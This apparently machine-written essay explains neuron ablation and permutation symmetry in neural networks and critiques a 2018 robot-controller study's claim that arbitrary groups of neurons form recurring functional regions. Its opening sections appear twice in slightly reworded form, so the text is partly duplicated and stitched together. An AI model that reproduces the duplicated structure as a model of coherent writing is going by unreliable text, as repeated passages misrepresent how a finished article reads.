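# Arbitrary groups of neurons, shared function, and regions that recur across training runs

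## Why is it a problem to divide a network's neurons into groups?

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of an artificial neural network does. They switch the part off in a trained network and observe how the output changes. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes lesion studies, in which neuroscientists damage a region of a brain and, if some behaviour suffers, assume that the region helps to produce it. Meyes, Lu and colleagues asked whether the same procedure could uncover a similar organisation inside artificial networks in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019).

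A layer of a neural network usually has nothing like a brain's anatomy to suggest where one region ends and the next begins, so anyone who wants to test it piece by piece has to decide what the pieces are. This is a problem for *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, a study of a robot controller by Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018). They conceded that their way of splitting the network "might be arbitrary" but still claimed to have found matching regions in separately trained networks.

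### Neurons, layers and training runs

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. It computes this output through one or more layers of neurons (many papers call them "units"). Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

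Take a network with two inputs, one layer of three neurons and one output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the function that a network of this kind computes as a sum with one term for each neuron:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ stands for the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ for its bias, σ for the fixed function and aⱼ for the outgoing weight, which scales the neuron's activation before it reaches the output. With invented weights and the input (2, 1), the sum works out as follows.

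| Position | Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | C | 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6.

The weights of a real network start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the outputs are good enough. This whole process is called a training run. Two runs can end up with quite different weights even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

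### Switching neurons off

Ablating neuron A means setting its activation to zero, though some researchers use its average activation. Setting it to zero lowers the output for the input above from 6 to 2. Ablating B instead raises the output from 6 to 7. In a network this small, one could stop there, with a complete list of what each neuron contributes.

In larger networks, ablating one neuron often changes very little, partly because of what researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, but overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4% because it is averaged over all 365 classes.

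Redundancy is the harder problem, because measuring single removals more precisely won't solve it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's top next word by an average of 0.42, compared with a mean probability of 0.57 before removal, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more abrupt effect in a model with 70 billion parameters. When the model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron off, 0.46 with two off and 0.000005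 with three off.

Researchers have also often seen other components appear to compensate for an ablated one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing is repaired, and that the apparent repair comes from counterweights that were already at work before the ablation. In either case, the output may change by less than the ablated neuron was contributing.

All this is a reason to ablate neurons in groups, but there are far too many groups to try. A layer of 200 neurons contains about 1.6 × 10²⁷ different groups of 20, and a machine that tested a billion groups a second would need about fifty billion years to test them all. If the whole layer is partitioned, so that each neuron is in exactly one of ten groups of 20, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ possible partitions. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) note in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that ablating single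 units avoids this combinatorial problem but has small or no effects.

So researchers need some rule for choosing groups, and the simplest is to go by position in the list, with neurons 1 to 20 in one group, neurons 21 to 40 in the next, and so on. Lillian and colleagues chose ten groups of adjacent neurons. The merit of this rule depends on whether adjacent neurons are related in some way.

### What a neuron's position means

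A neuron's position in a fully connected layer means nothing. If A and C in the three-neuron example trade places, each taking its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight along, position 1 now contributes 3, position 2 still contributes −1 and position 3 contributes 4. The output is still 3 − 1 + 4 = 6. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

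This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for deeper networks as well. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, who credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, give the general version. Write W and b for the weights and biases of a layer, V for the weights of the next layer, and P for a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the reordering passes straight through it, and the next layer receives

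VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b),

which is what it received before. (PᵀP reorders the neurons and then puts them back.) Three neurons have only six orderings, but for a three-layer network of width 512 Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of these symmetries. Nothing except the random seed determines which of the equivalent arrangements a training run ends up in.

If every neuron in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution and the training algorithm treats all positions alike, then every ordering of the neurons is equally likely. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) says that in ordinary layers, a given feature is equally likely to turn up at any neuron. Neurons 1 to 20 are therefore a random sample of the layer in terms of function.

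Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, are a partial exception. Such a layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image, and the resulting activations form a grid called a feature map. Each activation's position in the map matches the position of the image patch it came from, so neighbouring activations respond to neighbouring patches. But the layer has many filters, each with its own map, or "channel", and the order of the channels is again arbitrary. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) extends permutation invariance to channels. When Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated convolutional networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), they removed a whole feature map at a time and counted it as one unit.

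Lillian and colleagues argue that neighbouring neurons are likely to represent similar information because convolutions preserve the layout of the image. This argument seems to me to fail for the layer they cut, which is fully connected and comes after the convolutions.

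## Why is it a problem to divide a network's neurons into groups?

In ablation, a researcher switches off part of a trained artificial neural network and observes how the output changes, to find out what that part does. The idea comes from lesion studies in neuroscience. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes them, neuroscientists damage a region of a brain, and if some behaviour suffers, they assume that the region helps to produce it. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the same procedure could uncover a similar organisation inside artificial networks.

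A layer of a neural network usually has nothing like a brain's anatomy to suggest where one region ends and the next begins, so anyone who wants to test it group by group has to decide how to group the neurons. This is a problem for *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, a study of a robot controller by Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018). They conceded that their way of splitting the network "might be arbitrary" but still claimed to have found matching regions in separately trained networks.

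### Neurons, layers and training runs

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. It does this through one or more layers of neurons (many papers say "units"). Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes in all of the previous layer's outputs.

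Take a network with two inputs, one layer of three neurons and one output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the function that a network of this kind computes as a sum with one term for each neuron:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

wⱼ denotes the incoming weights of neuron j, bⱼ its bias, σ the fixed function, and aⱼ the outgoing weight, which scales the neuron's activation before it reaches the output. Here is the sum for the input (2, 1) with invented weights.

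| Position | Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | C | 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6.

A real network's weights start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Doing this once from scratch is called a training run. Two runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, can finish with quite different weights.

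### Switching neurons off

Ablating neuron A means setting its activation to zero (some researchers use its average activation instead). For the input above, ablating A lowers the output from 6 to 2, and ablating B raises it from 6 to 7. In a network this small, the analysis could end with a complete list of what each neuron contributes.

In larger networks, ablating one neuron often changes very little, partly because of what the researcher measures. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy, averaged over all 365 classes, fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which hid drops in accuracy of 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms.

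Redundancy is the harder problem, because measuring the effects of single removals more precisely does not solve it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage. With all six in place, the model's top next word had a mean probability of 0.57. Removing all six changed that word's probability by 0.42 on average, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a more abrupt effect in a model with 70 billion parameters. On a question about the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron off, 0.46 with two off and 0.000005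 with three off.

Researchers have also often seen other components appear to compensate for an ablated one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no repair takes place and that the effect comes from counterweights already at work before the ablation. Under either explanation, the output may change by less than the ablated neuron was contributing.

All this is a reason to ablate neurons in groups, but there are far too many groups to try. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 neurons from a layer of 200, and a machine that tested a billion choices a second would need some fifty billion years to test them all. There are even more ways to partition the whole layer so that each neuron is in exactly one group, about 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ for ten groups of 20. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) notes that ablating single units avoids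 this combinatorial problem but has little or no effect.

So researchers need a rule for choosing groups. The simplest is to group neurons by their position in the list, with neurons 1 to 20 in one group, 21 to 40 in the next, and so on. Lillian and colleagues used ten groups of adjacent neurons. This rule has merit only if adjacent neurons tend to share a function.

### What a neuron's position means

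The order of the neurons in a fully connected layer means nothing. Suppose A and C in the three-neuron example trade places, each keeping its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. Position 1 now contributes 3, position 2 still contributes −1 and position 3 contributes 4. The output is still 3 − 1 + 4 = 6, and it stays the same for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

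This is permutation symmetry, and it holds for deeper networks as well. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, who credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, give the general version. Write W and b for the weights and biases of a layer, V for the weights of the next layer, and P for a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replace W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the reordering passes straight through it, and the next layer receives

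VPᵀσ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wx + b) = Vσ(Wx + b),

which is what it received before. (PᵀP reorders the neurons and then puts them back.) Three neurons have only six orderings, but for a three-layer network of width 512 Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of these symmetries. Nothing except the random seed determines which of the equivalent arrangements a training run ends up in.

If the starting weights of every neuron in a layer come from the same distribution, and the training algorithm treats all positions alike, then every ordering of the neurons is equally likely. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) likewise says that a given feature is equally likely to appear at any neuron in an ordinary layer. In terms of function, neurons 1 to 20 are therefore a random sample of the layer.

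Convolutional layers, which are common in networks that process images, are a partial exception. Such a layer applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at each place in the image, and the resulting activations form a grid called a feature map. Neighbouring activations within a map respond to neighbouring patches of the image. But the layer has many filters, each with its own map, or "channel", and the order of the channels is also arbitrary. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) points out that permutation invariance applies to channels too. When Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated convolutional networks in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they removed a whole feature map at a time and counted it as one unit.

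Lillian and colleagues divide a fully connected layer into groups. They argue that convolutions preserve the layout of the image, which suggests that neighbouring neurons will represent similar information. But this layer comes after the convolutions, and each of its neurons takes input from the whole previous layer. Reordering the neurons would not change the robot's movements.

A neuron's position can be meaningful if the network was designed to make it so. The first two layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, consist of two branches that exchange no information. Voss and colleagues report that black-and-white edge filters gather in one branch and colour detectors in the other, and that this happens repeatedly when the network is retrained. *TopoLM* (2024) presents a language model whose training rewards adjacent units for responding similarly, and *Topoformer* (2025) gets a similar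 effect from spatial constraints inside the model. The robot controller had no special design of this kind.

### Three objections to arbitrary groups

The arbitrariness does damage in three separate ways, and an answer to one of them need not answer the others.

*A different partition would give a different description.* If we divide the three-neuron network into {A, B} and {C}, removing either group lowers the output by 3, and the layer seems to have two equally important parts. If we divide it into {A} and {B, C}, the drops are 4 and 2, so one part matters twice as much as the other. All four measurements are correct, but the claim about how many important parts there are comes from the choice of partition.

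Redundancy makes this worse. Suppose that six neurons like the ones for "an" were all in one layer of 200. A random partition into ten groups of 20 would put all six in the same group about once in 210,000 tries. Usually they would be spread across several groups, and removing any one group might have almost no visible effect. There is also no agreed way to partition a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, argues that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons or layers, and treats how to divide them as an open question. Even a careful search may not find a unique group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same answer, and that this happens more often when the model's confidence in that answer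 is low.

*A group's effect may describe none of its members.* For example, removing neurons A and B together might lower the output by 3, while removing A alone lowers it by 4 and removing B alone raises it by 1. The effects can also cancel completely, as in what Theiss and colleagues call "zero groups", sets of neurons whose outgoing weights offset one another. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 5 and −5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one changes it whenever the neuron is active. An experimenter who only removed the pair would conclude that it does nothing. Lillian and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem when they refer to a group's "average function", meaning what the ablation shows about its members taken together. A group that steers left on average could still contain many neurons that steer right.

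*Group 3 in one training run does not correspond to group 3 in the next.* After A and C trade places, positions 1 and 2 hold C and B, and removing them lowers the output by 2 instead of 3, even though the two networks compute the same function. In a layer of 200 neurons, if a second run were only a random reshuffle of the first, the chance that its group 3 held the same 20 neurons would be one in 1.6 × 10²⁷. Real runs differ by more than a reshuffle. Theiss and colleagues show that one network can use a single neuron where another network computing the same function spreads the work over several duplicates. In that case, even individual neurons have no one-to-one counterparts. Because a group in another run will almost never contain matching neurons, any counterpart to an arbitrary group has to be one with a similar effect.

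Researchers can address all three problems by removing each group, comparing how the output changes, and inferring the group's average function from those changes. They can then match groups from separate runs by how their removal changes the output, regardless of how the groups are numbered or which neurons they contain.

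## What did the 2018 robot study do, and what do its results show?

Lillian and colleagues made this argument in a short 2018 paper about a robot that plays the wire-loop game, in which the player guides a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. They wanted to know whether artificial networks, like the brain, keep working after considerable damage and have areas that specialise in different tasks.

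### The robot and its network

The robot learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, a program takes in the current situation (here an image), chooses a movement and receives a reward. Training adjusts the weights so that later movements bring more reward. An actor network chooses the movements, and a critic network evaluates them during training. Lillian and colleagues ablated the actor, a slightly modified version of a network from the group's earlier paper *Continuous Motion Planning for Industrial Robots based on Direct Sensory Input* (2018).

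Three convolutional layers, with 30, 15 and 10 filters, condense the image. They feed into two fully connected layers of 400 and 200 neurons, which lead to three outputs. One output sets forward movement on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two set sideways movement and rotation on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive values for left and negative values for right. At full scale, the loop moves 3 cm or turns by 90°. The group's controllers were never very precise. They rarely learned to go straight ahead even on a straight stretch of wire, although every movement without progress earned a reward of −1.

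Lillian and colleagues write that the network's outputs use ReLU, but ReLU never gives a negative number, so a robot built that way could not move or turn to the right. The real outputs presumably used some other function. They also write that they ablated the "second-to-last layer" but don't give its size. The 200-neuron layer is the most likely candidate, which would put 20 neurons in each group.

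### From ablations to clusters

Lillian and colleagues trained the controller from scratch five times, each time on a completely different wire, and stopped each run when the robot could successfully move along a wire. The runs differ in training data as well as random seed, so a match between them is harder to get, and more interesting, than a match between five runs on one wire.

They then divided the chosen layer of each network into ten groups of adjacent neurons. They switched off each group in turn by setting all its weights and biases to zero, restoring it before moving on to the next. With each group off, they recorded the network's outputs for 24 images, eight from each of three categories. They discarded forward movement, which hardly varied with the input, and kept sideways movement and rotation. With 24 images and two actions, each group has an effect profile of 48 numbers, and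 the five runs together give 50 profiles.

The researchers justify the arbitrary split in one sentence, arguing that by checking which outputs change, "we can identify the average function of the neurons in each group". For example, they expected that if a region helps turn the robot left, removing it would change the outputs for images of left-turning wires.

To match groups between runs, the researchers normalised each run's profiles and sorted all 50 with K-means, a standard method for dividing points into clusters. The user chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Here each point is one ablated group, and its 48 coordinates are the numbers in its profile. Two groups from different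 runs count as counterparts if they fall into the same cluster.

K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so Lillian and colleagues needed a way to choose k. They used the silhouette score, which compares how close a point is to its own cluster and to the next one. Let a be the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

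s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 if the point is deep inside a well-separated cluster, 0 if it fits the neighbouring cluster equally well, and negative if it is closer to the neighbouring cluster than to its own. The score of the whole clustering is the average over all points.

### Six clusters

Lillian and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 12. Six gave the best score, 0.309. This was far above the other scores, exceeding the median by 4.9 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). They inferred that the neurons serve six "loosely-defined roles".

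Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the five runs, and half contained groups from all five. Lillian and colleagues conclude from this that each new training run produces regions with the same functions as regions in other runs.

Removing a group of neurons shifted the network's output in the same direction whatever the image, but only a few groups shifted it by much. The direction differed between clusters. For example, removing groups from two of the six clusters moved the robot's output strongly to the right, so Lillian and colleagues inferred that those groups normally push it to the left. No single removal destroyed the network's ability to carry out an action. The researchers concluded that the network has both properties they were looking for, localised functions and resistance to damage.

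The individual measurements are sound. If removing a group moves the output to the right on all 24 images, then its neurons together were pushing the output to the left on those images, however arbitrary the group. But the paper also claims that the groups come in six types, that the types recur from run to run, and that a type corresponds to a region of the network. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the direction in which the output moves.

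### How much information is in a profile?

The direction of the shift caused by removing a group did not depend on the image. If the size of the shift did not depend much on the image either, then the group's profile of 48 numbers is roughly two numbers, one for sideways movement and one for rotation, each repeated 24 times, and it describes what the group does in less detail than its length suggests.

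In that case the other 46 numbers add nothing to the clustering. Suppose that two groups differ by Δl in their sideways shift and by Δr in their rotational shift. The squared distance between their profiles is then

24 (Δl)² + 24 (Δr)² = 24 [(Δl)² + (Δr)²],

which is the squared distance between two points in a plane, multiplied by 24. The same factor applies to every pair of groups, so K-means divides the profiles exactly as it would divide 50 points in the plane. The silhouette scores also stay the same, because the factor cancels.

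A match between groups from two runs is therefore weaker evidence of shared function than agreement on 48 independent measurements, which would almost certainly mean the groups were doing the same thing. Two groups that agree on a sideways push and a rotational push might have little else in common, because ten groups from any run will cover a good part of the range of directions in a plane.

The constant shift also doesn't fit the prediction about left-turning wires. A region that recognised left turns should affect the steering much more on images of left turns than on others. The shift Lillian and colleagues found looks more like a fixed offset, as if each group added roughly the same amount to the steering whatever the wire looked like. Setting neurons to zero can produce such an offset by itself, because it removes their average output along with their response to the image.

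### Are there really six types?

By the usual convention, an average silhouette above 0.7 indicates strong clusters, above 0.5 reasonable ones and above 0.25 weak ones. A score of 0.309 is near the bottom of the weak range. According to a table on the teaching site Hyperskill, the structure behind a score between 0.26 and 0.5 "might be artificial".

Such conventions are rules of thumb, and high scores are harder to reach when points vary in many dimensions. A better comparison is the score of data with no clusters. For example, 54 points on a regular grid, nine across and six down, are evenly spaced and form no clusters. If the grid is divided into six blocks of three by three, the average silhouette score is still 0.37, which is higher than 0.309.

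If the profiles vary in only two ways, their score of 0.309 is no better than that of points spread evenly over a rectangle. If they vary in more ways, a structureless cloud would score lower, and 0.309 might indicate real clusters. Lillian and colleagues could have settled this by clustering random points with the same spread as their data, but they report no such test.

Lillian and colleagues' best evidence for six types is that k = 6 did much better than the other ten values. This suggests that six clusters describe these 50 points better than five or seven would. It doesn't show that the points fall into separate clumps, because the grid also divides more neatly into six blocks than into five or seven. They also chose k using the same 50 profiles they then interpreted, and another five training runs might give a different number.

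### Would the clusters mix the runs by chance?

The central result is that each cluster mixes profiles from different runs, because this is the evidence that regions recur. To judge how surprising the mixture is, suppose the clusters had nothing to do with the runs. The 50 profiles, ten from each of five runs, fall into six clusters with an average of just over eight per cluster, so a typical cluster would resemble eight profiles drawn at random from the 50.

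There are C(50, 8) = 536,878,650 ways to draw them. To count the draws that include all five runs, start with all the draws and subtract those that miss a given run. This subtracts draws that miss two runs twice, so they have to go back in, and so on:

C(50, 8) − 5 C(40, 8) + 10 C(30, 8) − 10 C(20, 8) + 5 C(10, 8) = 209,625,000.

This is 39% of the total. The same method gives another 51% for draws with exactly four runs, so a random cluster of eight would meet the "at least four runs" standard about 90% of the time. This result depends on the size of the cluster, and Lillian and colleagues do not list their cluster sizes or make this calculation.

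| Profiles in the cluster | Chance of at least four runs | Chance of all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 5% |
| 6 | 67% | 14% |
| 8 | 90% | 39% |
| 9 | 94% | 51% |
| 12 | 99% | 78% |

If four clusters had eight members and two had nine, we would expect two or three of the six to include all five runs by chance. Lillian and colleagues found three. If we treat the clusters as independent, all six would include at least four runs somewhat more than half the time. The mixing would be more surprising if some of the real clusters were very small, but the published numbers show no more mixing than chance would produce.

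The spread of each run's profiles across the clusters is evidence against structure that is specific to a run. If each run had its own structure, its ten profiles would tend to group together, and the clusters would largely divide the profiles by run. That did not happen, even though each run used a different wire. But the spread would look the same if all 50 profiles came from a single cloud with no distinct groups. And if every run contained all six types of region, every cluster should include all five runs, but half of the clusters are missing one of the runs.

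The normalisation weakens even the argument against run-specific structure. Lillian and colleagues normalised each run separately without saying how. A common method subtracts each feature's average within the run and divides by the feature's spread. Suppose that removing each of the ten groups in one run shifts the output to the right, by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, and that the shifts in another run are the same size but to the left. No group in the first run has the same effect as any group in the second. After the averages are subtracted, both runs have the values −4.5, −3.5 and so on up to 4.5, so every group has an exact match in the other run. If Lillian and colleagues used this kind of normalisation, it produced part of the match between runs.

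The method also cannot show that a group lacks a counterpart. K-means assigns every profile to a cluster, even a profile far from all the others, and choosing the best available match will turn up something similar even in unrelated data.

### Are the groups regions?

Lillian and colleagues describe their groups of neurons as specialised parts of the network, like the areas of the motor cortex that control different parts of the body. The comparison fails because each group is in effect a random sample of a fully connected layer.

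Random samples of neurons can still have different effects. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons in random order, half of which push the steering left by one unit and half of which push it right by one unit. The whole layer is balanced, but a group of 20 will seldom contain exactly ten of each. About one group in ten will have at least 14 neurons on the same side, and removing that group will shift the output by 8 units or more. An experimenter who divided this layer into ten groups would typically find several with small effects and perhaps one with a large effect, with some groups steering left and others right. Another training run would give a similar mix. Lillian and colleagues' results look much like the results from this imaginary layer, which has no regions.

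The study's claim to have found "clear localization of function" does not follow from its data. The neurons in a functional region must share a function more than random sets of the same size do, and the study did not compare its groups with random sets. One could test this by shuffling the neurons before cutting the layer into groups, and repeating the analysis many times. The shuffled groups would probably behave just like the original ones because of permutation symmetry.

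Untrained networks would be another useful baseline. Their neurons also have positive and negative outgoing weights, so removing groups of them would also shift the outputs in various directions. If the profiles of five untrained networks formed clusters as mixed as those of the five trained ones, the clusters could not be evidence of anything the robot had learned. Lillian and colleagues tested neither baseline.

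Dropout is a simpler explanation for the evidence of resistance to damage than a likeness to the brain. Training used a dropout rate of 0.2, so each step switched off about a fifth of the layer's neurons at random. One ablated group is a tenth of the layer. Networks trained with twice that loss ought to survive it, and a controller trained without dropout would have been a fairer test. Lillian and colleagues also base this finding on the outputs for stored images, and report no attempt to steer the robot along a wire with a group missing. Small steering errors can add up over many steps, so a modest shift in each output might still have made the loop touch the wire.

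Lillian and colleagues call their results a first step. They name the size of the groups as a particular problem, since smaller or larger groups might give different results. They also wanted more data, which were hard to collect because the robot had to train in real time. Both points are fair, but more data of the same kind would not help much. With a thousand runs, we could estimate the distribution of shifts very precisely and still not know whether random groups produce the same distribution.

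### Later studies by the same researchers

Meyes and Meisen continued this work with other colleagues and gradually moved away from a single fixed partition. In their 2019 paper on ablation, Meyes and colleagues removed units singly and in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together, as one would expect if each unit could partly compensate for the loss of the other. They also grouped the filters of VGG-19, an image classifier, by similarity, so the members of a group at least had something in common before removal.

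In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) studied three image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. Removing small fractions of a layer made little difference to accuracy, so they removed half of a layer at a time, choosing the half at random, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. In the digit network, accuracy fell most on sevens and least on threes. Averaging over 100 random halves keeps one unusual choice from determining the result, but the average describes the whole layer rather than any particular group of neurons within it.

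In the same paper, Meyes and colleagues also define groups without using position. They looked for "functional neuron populations", sets of neurons that are active together or whose removal affects accuracy in a similar way. The neurons that were most active for a class of images were often different from those that responded most selectively to it, and from those whose removal most reduced accuracy on it. This complicates the idea of a group's average function, because the function then depends on which measurement the experimenter takes.

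Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ran the study closest to the robot experiment, *How Do You Act?*. They trained an actor with the same type of algorithm on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and doing both. Instead of using ten fixed groups, they switched off a window of adjacent units, let the actor attempt the whole task, then moved the window along by ten units and tried again. They used windows covering from 5% to 90% of a layer. This improves on the 2018 design because the windows overlap, so the result depends less on where one group happens to end, and because they measured success at the task instead of a change in the output for a stored image.

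Removing a 5% block of units from the first layer usually made little difference to the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. But the actor failed when Meyes and colleagues removed units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289. A fixed partition that split either block down the middle might have missed that block's effect. Some larger removals improved the score. Meyes and colleagues also noticed that damage to the first layer mainly hurt the two tasks with a swing-up, while damage to the second mainly hurt the two tasks with a cart. They suggest that the two layers hold different skills.

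Units 100 to 119 are best understood as a sample that happened to include important units, perhaps only one or two. Meyes and colleagues did not look for counterparts of those units in a retrained actor. They studied a single agent, which they say strongly limits how far their results apply to other networks.

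## What does removing an arbitrary group of neurons measure?

In one simple case, removing an arbitrary group measures what Lillian and colleagues said it does, the average function of the group's members. This is the case of a linear readout, where the output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations:

y(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ(x)

Here hⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j for the input x, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and c is the output's bias. Zero ablation of a group G deletes the group's terms and leaves the other terms alone, so the output changes by

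−Σ aⱼhⱼ(x), summed over the neurons j in G.

Removing neuron j alone changes the output by −aⱼhⱼ(x), so removing a group changes it by exactly the sum of its members' individual effects. Dividing that sum by the size of the group gives their average effect. This holds for every input and any group.

The robot controller comes close to this case. If the ablated layer was the one with 200 neurons, it feeds directly into the three outputs, each of which applies a final function to a weighted sum. The addition is exact for the weighted sum but not for the final function's output.

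### How much the averages leave out

Ten averages give much less information about a layer than 200 separate effects. We can show the loss in full with a layer of six neurons. If the neurons contribute 4, 4, 1, 1, −2 and −2 to the steering for some image, their average is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 9 + 9 = 36. If we then split the neurons into three pairs and replace each neuron's contribution with its pair's average, how much of the 36 remains depends on which of the 15 possible pairings we use.

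| Partition | Group averages | Variation kept | Number of such partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron with its equal | 4, 1, −2 | 100% | 1 |
| Only the two 4s together | 4, −0.5, −0.5 | 75% | 2 |
| Only the two −2s together | 2.5, 2.5, −2 | 75% | 2 |
| No equal neurons together | 2.5, 1, −0.5 | 25% | 8 |
| Only the two 1s together | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2 |

An experimenter who used one of the partitions in the bottom row would find that removing any of the three groups has the same effect, and might conclude that the layer is uniform. The average share kept over all 15 partitions is 40%.

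The general formula comes from sampling theory. If n neurons have effects with variance σ², the average of g neurons drawn at random without replacement has variance

(σ²/g) × (n − g)/(n − 1).

With k equal groups, n = kg, and this simplifies to σ²(k − 1)/(n − 1). For three pairs of neurons the share is 2/5, as in the table. For 200 neurons in ten groups it is 9/199, or about 4.5%. The share does not depend on how the effects are distributed. It is the same for each image and each output, so it also holds for the whole effect profile. A partition that grouped only neurons with identical effects would keep 100%.

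The missing 95.5% consists of differences between neurons in the same group. Ten sums cannot determine 200 unknowns, but dividing the same layer into groups in many different ways would give more equations.

This loss is easy to overlook because the group effects can still look large and varied. The experimenter sees the summed effect of 20 neurons, which varies 20 times as much as their average effect. If the effects of single neurons have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of random groups have a standard deviation of 0.21, and the sums have a standard deviation of 4.3. Ten random groups will therefore differ from one another about four times as much as ten single neurons would, even in a layer with no organisation.

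In a related comparison, Zhou and colleagues used a random rotation to replace the units in their image classifiers with an equal number of random mixtures of units, which leaves the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. Single units were more specialised towards particular classes than the mixtures. Units and mixtures differed only slightly in their importance for overall accuracy, so the specialisation would be hard to see in one overall score.

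### When an arbitrary partition still helps

A partition by position can locate a neuron whose effect is far larger than the rest. If one neuron has an effect of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the group that contains it will stand out. The experimenter can then remove that group's 20 members one at a time and find the neuron after 30 ablations in total instead of 200. A neuron with an effect of 4 would usually be hidden by the ordinary differences between groups.

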